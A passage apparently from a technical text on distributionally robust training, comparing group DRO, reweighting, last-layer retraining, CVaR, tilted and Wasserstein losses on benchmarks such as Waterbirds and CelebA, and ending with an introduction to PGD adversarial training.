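Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that poses a problem similar to the cow-and-camel one. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a picture of water or land. The model has to separate waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

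CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, used here for the task of telling blond hair from dark hair, with gender as the spurious attribute. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to determine whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers often used negation words such as "never" and "nothing" when writing contradictions, so these words predict the label "contradiction". The three labels, each with and without a negation word, give six groups. In the smallest group, which has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first.

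The smallest group makes up about 1% of the data in each problem. On Waterbirds, a model that misclassified every waterbird shown on land would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 network for the images and a pretrained BERT model for the sentences. They trained in three ways. Under standard settings, training continued until the network fitted the data, which took 300 passes through Waterbirds and 50 through CelebA. The second version used a much stronger ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty, a term in the loss that grows with the squared size of the parameters. Its coefficient rose from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The third version, early stopping, kept the standard penalty but ended after one pass through the images or three through MultiNLI. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

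| Training | Data | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
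| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, group DRO did not change worst-group accuracy on CelebA and barely changed it on MultiNLI. With early stopping, group DRO raised CelebA's worst-group accuracy to 88.3%, but average accuracy was three points lower than with standard ERM. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped, not a stronger ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty.

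### Why a perfect fit removes the difference

Because losses are never negative, an average training loss of zero means that the loss is zero on every example and therefore in every group. If a model fits the training set perfectly, no other model can do better on either the average loss or the worst-group loss.

Cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, but the argument also holds when the loss is very small. The smallest Waterbirds group contains one in 86 of the training examples, so its average loss can be at most 86 times the overall average. Once the overall average has fallen to 0.0001, no group can have a training loss above 0.0086. Raising a group's weight at that point has little effect, because the weight multiplies a gradient that is close to zero.

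The networks in the standard rows had reached this state, with training accuracy of at least 99% in every group. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from about 100% in training to 41.1% on test data, so the network had memorised many of the blond men without learning to recognise blond men in general. Waterbirds is an exception that the argument allows. Group DRO reached 76.9% there even with a perfect training fit, compared with 60.0% for ERM. Two procedures with the same set of perfect solutions can still end at different ones, as the identical training runs with different seeds did.

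A strong penalty or early stopping leaves some training loss, and the training objective determines how that loss is distributed across groups. ERM leaves it in the smallest groups, where it raises the average loss least. With the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training set was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularisation also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so more of group DRO's gain in training carried over to new images. But the same regularisation lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy. After one pass through Waterbirds, the ERM network correctly classified 93.8% of test images overall and 6.7% of those in the worst group.

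### Correcting for group size

Even with strong regularisation, small groups generalise less well. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group, and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of this gap to each group's training loss:

$$\min_{h \in H} \; \max_{g} \; \Big\{ L_g(h) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}$$

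The developer tunes the constant *C*, and the square root follows the usual form of theoretical bounds on overfitting. The best value on Waterbirds was 2, which makes the adjustment 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 images in the largest group. The two groups therefore count as equal only when the small group's loss is about 0.23 lower than the large group's.

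The adjustment contains no model parameters, so it has no gradient and affects training only by changing which group gets the most weight. It would have no effect in ERM because it would add the same constant to every model's score. It also can't help a network that already fits all its training data, because even the group with the most weight would have almost no gradient. The adjustment therefore needs to be combined with regularisation.

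With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points and average accuracy hardly changed. When *C* was set too high, at 4, the small Waterbirds groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

### Balancing the groups

A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often and minimise the average loss on the resulting examples. This is group DRO without the second step, with every weight fixed at 1/*m*. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two approaches after choosing the penalty and stopping time for each by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The worst-group columns of the table give one standard deviation in brackets.

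| Data | ERM, average | Balanced, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Balanced, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the two image problems, balancing alone brought most of the improvement. Group DRO did better than balancing by about two standard deviations on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA, if the errors in the two methods' accuracies are independent. These leads are fairly weak evidence, because the standard deviations reflect only the size of the test groups, not differences between training runs. On Waterbirds, group DRO's average accuracy was also 1.6 points lower. Its advantage was much clearer on MultiNLI, where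 balancing did slightly worse than ERM on the worst group and group DRO did almost 13 points better than balancing. Sagawa and colleagues think that balancing overemphasised the rarest group in MultiNLI at the expense of the others.

Weighting groups equally does not make their losses equal, because some groups are harder to fit than others. For convex losses, a model with the lowest possible worst-group loss always minimises the average loss under some fixed set of group weights, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. A simplified version of the researchers' counterexample has two groups and three possible models. The first model has losses of 0 and 1, the second has losses of 1 and 0, and the third has a loss of 0.6 on both groups. The third has the lowest worst-group loss, at 0.6 instead of 1, but no weighting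 selects it, because its weighted average is always 0.6 and either the first or the second model always has one of 0.5 or less.

A developer can give a small group more influence by multiplying its losses or by sampling it more often. Multiplying a few examples' losses by a large factor makes the updates noisier. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, show that the choice matters even more in differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. The standard private method caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. Giving the smallest Waterbirds group half of the total weight would multiply the loss on each of its images by about 43, and the cap could cancel most of that increase.

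Cairney-Leeming and colleagues therefore change how many examples they sample from each group, and set a separate cap for each group to keep the privacy guarantee the same. They report substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, with no loss of average accuracy. Larger groups can still overwhelm very small ones, because under a fixed privacy budget and a long training run, the most a group can contribute to an update is proportional to its size.

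### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer computes its answer as a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers extract from the input. An animal classifier that relies on the background may have failed to extract the animal's shape, or it may have extracted both shape and background but given the background too much weight. Retraining only the last layer can help distinguish these explanations, because it can change the weights but cannot create new features.

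Kirichenko and colleagues developed a method of this kind called deep feature reweighting. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the developer trains the whole network with ERM, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. In the original experiments, the balanced set was a quarter of the size of the training set, and the results were similar to those of group DRO. If reweighting existing features is enough to match group DRO, which updates the whole network, then the network must already have learned from ERM much of what it needed to recognise the right object.

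In the cow example with the weak cue, a balanced set has half of the cows on grass and half on sand. The background's contribution to the log-odds therefore falls from 2.9 to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the contribution of the animal's appearance stays at 1.7. Retraining on that set would turn the model that follows the background into the animal-only model.

The balanced set should consist of examples that the network has not trained on. A network that has memorised its training images has almost no loss on them, so retraining on them barely changes the last layer. Group DRO fails for the same reason when a network fits all its data. Delzer and Bender had this problem when they took the balanced set from the original training data. In most of their tests, the network already classified all 32 images correctly, and retraining changed little. In the one data set where the network started at 81.6%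 accuracy on the balanced images, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%.

### Finding the groups from a model's mistakes

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Deep feature reweighting needs labels only for its balanced set, but someone still has to define the groups. Just Train Twice (2021) avoids labelling the training set by using a first model's mistakes in place of group labels. The developer trains a first, weaker model with ERM, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those examples.

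The results of Sagawa and colleagues show why upweighting a first model's mistakes could work. After one pass through the training data, their ERM network misclassified 6.2% of Waterbirds test images overall, but 93.3% of those in the worst group. If that group was waterbirds on land, it accounted for about 18% of all the mistakes despite making up only 1.2% of the images in the training mix. Extra weight on the mistakes would therefore fall disproportionately on that group, though most of it would still go to other images. The first model has to be weak, because after 300 passes the network made no mistakes on its training data, which would leave none to upweight.

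Mistakes are an imperfect substitute for groups. A mislabeled example is also likely to be on the list of mistakes, and the second model would then give extra weight to the wrong answer. Feoktistov and colleagues describe a two-phase method of this type as a heuristic without theoretical guarantees. Developers also still have to choose settings, and those who don't know the groups cannot arrange for the generous validation data that Delzer and Bender noted in earlier evaluations. Other methods that don't use group labels change the loss itself to give more weight to high-loss examples.

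### Groups of eight images

Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their validation set made tuning easier. Because they created Waterbirds themselves, they could put half of each kind of bird on each background in that set. In an ordinary project, the validation data would be as skewed as the training data, and they expected tuning for worst-group accuracy to be harder and noisier.

Delzer and Bender tested that situation on four tasks, each in a symmetric and an asymmetric version. Each of the eight resulting data sets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. The symmetric versions had two small groups, one for each label, and the asymmetric versions had one. Each small group had eight training images and two validation images. In Squares, an artificial task, the model classifies a small square by its brightness, and the background brightness acts as the shortcut. Smiling uses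 CelebA faces with a watermark that is usually bolder on smiling faces. Blond uses the same pairing of hair colour and gender as Sagawa and colleagues. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides whose colour reveals the hospital. A ninth data set, Follicles, has 1,507 real microscope images, in which the size of an ovarian follicle is a shortcut for its stage of development. Its smallest group had 93 training images.

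The researchers trained a small network on each data set with ERM and then tried to correct it. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. Methods that need group labels were given the true ones. The last column shows counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which creates altered copies of the images that change the model's prediction. An expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. Copies in which only the shortcut has changed are added to the training data with their original label.

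| Data | Before correction | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
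| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy in eight of the nine cases, but often left it close to or below 50%. On Blond, it gained one or two points and reached at most 43.0%, compared with the 88.9% that Sagawa and colleagues achieved on CelebA with the same attributes. Sagawa and colleagues started from pretrained weights and had 1,387 training images of blond men, while Delzer and Bender started from random weights and had eight images in each small group.

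Delzer and Bender's design also put both established methods at a disadvantage. They applied group DRO to a network that had already finished ERM training, and in most cases there was almost no training loss left to reduce. They retrained the last layer on reused training images instead of a held-out set, which they say probably made that method less effective. They made these choices so that every method would start from the same network and the same data.

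Unlike the other methods, CFKD had help from a second network, which the researchers had trained on balanced data and used in place of a human expert. Bender is also the lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD. The results are good evidence that group DRO and last-layer retraining struggle with eight examples per group, but weaker evidence about how much better CFKD would do with a real expert.

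The tiny validation groups also made it very hard to choose between trained models. Measured accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time on such a group has a 25% chance of getting both images right. If ten such models make independent errors, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Delzer and Bender checked group DRO on the validation data after every training pass, often for several hundred passes, and kept the version with the highest average accuracy across groups. Their validation scores consistently overestimated test scores. The problem was worst for methods with many settings to tune, and they suggest that group DRO gave fairly steady results partly because it had so few.

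### When the group labels are uncertain

Group DRO can tolerate some errors in how the developer defines the groups, if there are enough data. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without the gender label. They defined 64 groups using hair colour, a attribute related to gender (whether the person wears lipstick), and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and an oval face. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender label and 37.8% for ERM with the same strong penalty. This is encouraging for a developer who can guess roughly where the shortcut lies, but CelebA has an average of about 2,500 training images for each of the 64 groups, and a set of 800 images would have about 12.

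Delzer and Bender tried to infer the labels with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which produces a heat map for each image showing which areas influenced the model's answer, then groups similar maps. Images on which the model used a shortcut should form their own cluster. The technique worked well on Squares, where the shortcut was simple. It gave no usable labels for Blond, and only 20% of the images in one of the small groups it proposed for Smiling belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never gave useful groups, so the researchers mostly had to draw the clusters by hand.

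On the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with true labels but only 38.6% with inferred ones, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. On the symmetric Smiling data, it was 40.8% with inferred labels, which were often wrong, and only 4.8% with true ones. Worse labels should not improve the result so much, and Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the tiny validation groups. Many of the smaller differences in their results could therefore also be due to chance.

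Two other approaches put the uncertainty into the objective. Ghosal and Li (2023) gave each example a probability of belonging to each group instead of a single group label. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) accepted the labels but questioned whether a group's training sample reflects its true distribution. The sample may be small, or conditions may have changed since the developer collected it.

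Konti and colleagues surround each group's training data with an ambiguity set of its own, which contains all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance. The objective takes the worst distribution within each group and then the worst mixture of groups:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g \; \sup_{P \,:\, W(P,\hat P_g) \le \epsilon_g} \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

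For neural networks, the algorithm approximates the innermost step by altering each training example to increase its loss minus a penalty for how far the example has moved. It then raises the weights of the groups with high losses on the altered examples and updates the model. With every *ε<sub>g</sub>* set to zero, the objective reduces to ordinary group DRO. A larger *ε<sub>g</sub>* could help with a group like the 56 waterbirds on land, whose few images cover only part of the range the model will be used on. It would not correct a wrong group label, because the method takes each example's group membership as given.

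## Weighting the highest losses when no groups are known

A developer who can't identify the groups at risk can still measure the loss on every training example. Tail objectives give the examples with the highest losses the most weight in training. If the model is failing on an unlabelled group, members of that group should be among those examples. Mislabelled examples will be among them too, and most problems with tail objectives arise because the two can't be distinguished by loss alone.

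### The average of the worst losses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst share α of the losses. With ten training examples and α = 20%, it is the mean of the two highest losses. At α = 100% it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the single highest loss. If ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the loss on example *i*, an equivalent definition, known as the dual form, is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0) \Big\}$$

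The number η is a threshold, and examples with losses below it contribute nothing to the sum. At the best threshold, only the worst fraction α of the losses exceed η. The dual form is convenient for training because the developer can adjust η along with the model's parameters.

Suppose model 1 has nine losses of 0.1 and one of 3.0, while model 2 has ten losses of 0.5. Their averages are 0.39 and 0.5, so ERM selects model 1. At α = 20%, the CVaR of model 1 is (3.0 + 0.1)/2 = 1.55. The dual form gives the same value with η = 0.1, since the losses exceed 0.1 by 0.29 on average and 0.1 + 0.29/0.2 = 1.55. Model 2 has a CVaR of 0.5 at every α, so it is better by this measure whenever α is below 72.5%.

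CVaR is a form of DRO in which an example's weight can rise from 1/*n* to at most 1/(α*n*), or from 10% to 50% in this case. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show in *DORO* how this helps when the groups are unknown. If every group makes up at least a share α of the population, no group's average loss can exceed CVaR<sub>α</sub>, which is the average over the worst share α. A developer therefore needs to know only the size of the smallest group to bound every group's average loss. The bound can be far too high, though. If the high losses are spread evenly across the groups, CVaR will be large even though every group has the same average loss.

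### Tilting the loss

CVaR ignores every example below its threshold. The exponentially tilted loss keeps all the examples and raises their weights smoothly:

$$A_\tau = \tau \log \Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\ell_i/\tau} \Big)$$

This is the quantity *A*<sub>τ</sub> from the first section, with each example as its own group. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, show that its gradient is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with weights proportional to *e*<sup>ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>/τ</sup>. It is also the form that DRO takes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

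$$A_\tau = \max_{q} \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \ell_i - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, u) \Big\}$$

Here *q* is any set of non-negative weights that sum to one, and *u* gives every example the weight 1/*n*. The maximum is the largest value of the weighted average loss minus a penalty for moving away from equal weights. If the developer sets a hard limit on the divergence instead of penalizing it, the worst-case weights are normally still exponential, and the limit determines τ.

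| Objective | Model 1 | Model 2 | Weight on model 1's loss of 3.0 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.39 | 0.50 | 10% | Model 1 |
| Tilted, τ = 10 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 13% | Model 1 |
| Tilted, τ = 1 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 67% | Model 2 |
| CVaR, α = 20% | 1.55 | 0.50 | 50% | Model 2 |

At τ = 1, the weighted average loss of model 1 is 2.04, and subtracting the penalty of 0.94 leaves 1.10. The two models tie when τ is about 4.1. Whether τ should be above or below that value depends on how much the developer cares about the one example that model 1 gets badly wrong.

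When τ is large, *A*<sub>τ</sub> is close to the average loss plus the variance of the losses divided by 2τ. A mild tilt therefore penalizes uneven performance. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), an earlier paper on the same method, proves that, under certain assumptions about the loss, a stronger tilt never raises the trained model's highest loss and never lowers its average loss. A small τ also makes training harder, because the gradient changes more abruptly as the parameters move. In experiments by Li and colleagues, training took up to two or three times as long as ERM.

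### Moving examples instead of reweighting them

Unlike CVaR and the tilted loss, Wasserstein DRO also guards against inputs that nobody collected:

$$\min_{h \in H} \; \sup_{Q \,:\, W(Q, \hat P) \le \varrho} \; \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

Here *W* is the Wasserstein distance between *Q* and the training data *P̂*. Some versions limit the average distance that examples move, and others limit each example's distance separately.

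For a small radius ϱ, this acts much like a penalty on the size of the model's weights. Take a linear model that predicts a number *y* as *w*·*x*, with the squared error as its loss, and let each input move by at most ϱ. The error *r* = *y* − *w*·*x* can then grow by at most ϱ‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector, so the worst-case loss on the example is

$$(|r| + \varrho \|w\|)^2 = r^2 + 2\varrho\, |r|\, \|w\| + \varrho^2 \|w\|^2$$

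When ϱ is small, the last term is negligible, leaving the ordinary loss plus a penalty proportional to ‖*w*‖. Hanselle and colleagues derive the same first-order penalty. For example, if ϱ is 0.01 and a model has an error of 0.2 on some input, its loss rises from 0.040 to 0.044 when ‖*w*‖ = 1 and to 0.090 when ‖*w*‖ = 10. The second increase is greater because large weights magnify a small change in the input.

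*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) extends this to other smooth losses. As the radius shrinks, the worst-case loss approaches the average loss plus ϱ times a measure of how steeply the loss changes with the input. If the limit applies only to the average distance that examples move, a few examples can use all of it. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) connects the worst-case loss under this average limit to a penalty on the loss's steepest slope, which for logistic regression is again ‖*w*‖. Penalizing the slope directly can make a convex training problem non-convex, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) presents the Wasserstein worst case as a convex substitute.

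In a deep network, the slope is no longer a simple function of the size of the weights, and developers usually approximate the worst case by altering the training inputs, as Konti and colleagues do. A small radius can cover sensor noise or slight blur, but not a change from grass to sand.

### Worst cases that could not happen

At α = 20%, the worst case for model 1 is a population made up equally of two examples, one with a high loss, that may have nothing else to do with each other. No hospital or region would produce such a population, and training for it may reduce accuracy for no benefit. Sagawa and colleagues chose predefined groups partly for this reason.

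CVaR can be useful even if nobody expects this population to occur, because the population's average loss is an upper limit on the average loss of every group of at least a certain size, including groups the developer has never thought of. That is a good reason to use CVaR when failure on an unknown group would be very harmful, but it doesn't make the drop in accuracy any smaller.

The other remedy is to narrow the ambiguity set. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a developer has labelled data from several sources, such as hospitals, and unlabelled inputs from the place where the model will be used. The method takes the new place's input distribution as given. Only the relationship between inputs and labels can vary, and it must be a mixture of the relationships in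 the labelled sources.

In a simulation with two sources, this method had a lower worst-case loss than both group DRO and ERM, whatever the proportions of the sources. The comparison favoured this method because it measured the worst case over the same set of distributions that the method trains on. The method also needs several labelled sources and a sample from the new setting, which a developer with no known groups may not have.

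### When a tail objective chooses the same classifier as ERM

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) show in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for classification, DRO can produce the same classifier as ERM when it reweights individual examples within a limit on the KL divergence or a related measure.

The simplest case is a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. All wrong answers have the same loss, so the worst reweighting shifts weight from right answers to wrong ones, and the result depends only on how many answers are wrong. Model A from the first section was wrong on 4.95% of cases, including 80% of the rare ones, and model B was wrong on 5%. The CVaR at α = 20% is 0.2475 for A and 0.25 for B, so A still does better, as it does on the plain average. No tilt over individual examples reverses that order either. The tilt in the first section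 reversed it only because it applied to the two groups.

Networks train on cross-entropy, which distinguishes between mild and severe mistakes. But Hu and colleagues prove that if the model can express any function and the data are unlimited, minimising cross-entropy under the worst-case reweighting still produces the same answers as the best in-distribution classifier, at least on inputs with nonzero weight under that reweighting.

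In the cow classifier with the weak cue, for example, the best ID model gives "camel" a probability of 0.77 when the animal looks like a cow but the background is sand. For a model that can express any function, minimising *A*<sub>τ</sub> multiplies all such log-odds by τ/(1 + τ). At τ = 1 the log-odds halve and the probability falls to 0.65, so the model still answers "camel". It follows the background for any positive τ, so its accuracy still collapses when the correlation reverses. If the model did switch to "cow" on these inputs, the camels among them, which outnumber the cows, would have the higher losses, and their combined weight would push the answer back to "camel".

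The result is weaker for real models, which have limited flexibility and limited data. Hu and colleagues show that, for models with a single numerical output, any point where DRO training can converge is also a point where ERM can converge with a steeper loss, which rises faster where the original loss is already high. Training with a steeper loss can produce a different classifier when the set of possible classifiers is restricted, but it still optimizes for the training distribution and is more sensitive to outliers.

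Hu and colleagues' remedy is to give all the examples in a category the same weight. The developer defines the categories from knowledge of the likely shift, so this approach returns to the group objectives of the previous section. Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of DRO with ERM on eight data sets, using linear classifiers. The categories were the classes in eight of the comparisons and subcategories within the classes in four.

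DRO over individual examples had a higher average error than ERM in all 12 comparisons. Its worst-case error, found by reweighting the categories in the test data, was higher than ERM's in nine comparisons, the same in one and lower in two. DRO over categories had a lower worst-case error than ERM in 11 of the 12. On a letter-recognition task, for example, it reduced the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the average error from 14.3% to 19.3%. DRO over categories had the advantage of knowing the categories used in the test, but the results show that reweighting individual examples was a poor substitute for that knowledge.

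### Mislabelled examples have high losses too

Like Just Train Twice, tail objectives have the weakness of giving extra weight to mislabelled examples. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), which supports giving hard examples more weight, acknowledges that outliers often make DRO training unstable and its results poor.

Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a data set used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. CVaR and χ²-DRO, a variant that limits the squared changes in the weights, both had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM. Their test accuracy also fluctuated during training, although their training and test losses fell steadily, so the optimiser was not the cause.

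The researchers then removed the 1,000 training examples, out of 5,049, on which ERM models had the highest losses, and both DRO methods became accurate and stable. High loss does not prove that an example is an outlier, as *Contextures* (2025) concedes in presenting the same experiments, and removing a fifth of the data this way may simply have made the task easier. A second test is more convincing. When the researchers randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ERM's accuracy fell only slightly, but both DRO methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

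One response is to discard the highest losses and then train on the worst of the rest. Zhai and colleagues do this in their method, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation). At each step, it drops the share ε of examples with the highest losses in a small batch and computes CVaR or the χ² objective on the remainder. With ε = 10%, DORO drops model 1's one high loss, so model 1 scores 0.1 and now beats model 2. That is the right choice if the dropped example had a wrong label, but not if it was the only member of a rare group.

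A negative τ in the tilted loss also reduces the influence of high losses. At τ = −1, the loss of 3.0 has a weight of 0.6%, and model 1 scores 0.20. Li and colleagues recommend a negative τ for data with outliers and a positive τ when the difficult examples matter. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) combines both aims in a formulation that reduces to ordinary DRO when the data contain no outliers, and to ordinary outlier-resistant training when the ambiguity set contains only one distribution. But the loss alone cannot distinguish a wrong label from a rare case, so the developer still has to judge how much of the data is likely to be wrong.

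### Results with deep networks

Zhai and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 image network on the hair-colour task from CelebA and a BERT model on CivilComments, the abusive-comment data set in *WILDS*. They defined 16 overlapping groups for each of these data sets and four for COMPAS, but trained without group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

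| Data | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | χ²-DRO | χ² with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 (0.2) | 68.2 (0.3) | 69.1 (0.1) | 67.3 (0.6) | 69.2 (0.1) |
| CelebA | 53.9 (2.0) | 66.4 (2.3) | 72.2 (3.1) | 67.8 (3.2) | 68.3 (1.8) |
| CivilComments | 64.6 (2.5) | 63.9 (4.4) | 68.0 (2.1) | 65.6 (1.5) | 67.2 (2.5) |

The clearest success is on CelebA, where plain CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points but lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. The worst-group gain shows that training real networks on tail objectives doesn't always produce the ERM classifier. On CivilComments, plain CVaR did no better than ERM on the worst group and lost about three points of average accuracy. DORO helped there, but its confidence interval overlaps with ERM's, and on COMPAS its lead over ERM is less than half a point.

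CVaR was also unstable on CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy varied between passes through the training data with a standard deviation of 21.5 points, compared with 8.6 for ERM. Dropping the top 1% of losses reduced CVaR's standard deviation to 16.8. The result therefore depended heavily on which checkpoint the researchers kept, and they chose checkpoints by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. They tried several ways of choosing without those labels and found none satisfactory. These figures therefore show what a tail objective can achieve when group labels are available for choosing a checkpoint but not for training, which is easier than having no group labels at all.

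The theory was also a poor guide to α. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, but both versions of DORO worked best at α = 25%. This may be because at α = 0.8%, only about one image in a batch of 128 would be above the threshold, so each training step would depend mostly on that image.

Feoktistov and colleagues identify another problem with exact tilted weights in deep learning. Early in training, a high loss may mean only that the network has not learned much yet, but the exponential weights still increase immediately. A small τ can also produce numbers too large to compute with. Their optimiser instead updates the weights gradually, and they report better results than ERM and earlier DRO methods on several kinds of uneven data.

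In the 2026 comparison by Hanselle and colleagues, tilting individual losses did little by itself. With settings tuned on clean validation data, the error on corrupted images was 26.0% with the tilt, 25.1% with ERM and 19.5% with Wasserstein DRO. Tuning the tilt on the same corruptions used in the test lowered its error only to 24.4%. These results fit the kind of shift, because corruption alters every image but leaves the mix of images the same. On Waterbirds, where the mix does change, applying a fairly strong tilt to the four known groups raised worst-group accuracy from 76.6% with ERM to 82.4%.

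## Training on deliberately altered inputs

Reweighting clean photographs cannot prepare a model for blurred or tampered ones, because the reweighted data still contains only clean photographs. Adversarial training alters the inputs. It searches for a small change to each input that raises the model's loss as much as possible, then updates the model to give the right answer anyway. Models trained this way resist many attacks that completely defeat ordinary models, but they usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Researchers disagree about whether this drop in accuracy is avoidable.

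### The objective and the search for the worst change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the objective as a minimum over models of a maximum over small changes:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the change to input *i*. Its ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so each pixel value can change by at most *ε*. A common limit is 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. The label stays the same, on the assumption that so small a change doesn't alter what the image shows. This objective is a form of Wasserstein DRO with a separate limit on how far each example can move.

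Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step runs as follows.

1. Take a small batch of training images and move each one to a random point within *ε* of the original.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount *α* in the direction that raises the loss.
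4. Return any pixel that is now more than *ε* from its original value to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the parameters by an ordinary gradient step on the altered images with their original labels.

Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, *ε* is 8 and *α* is 2. If the altered value starts at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each parameter update therefore needed eight gradient computations instead of one.

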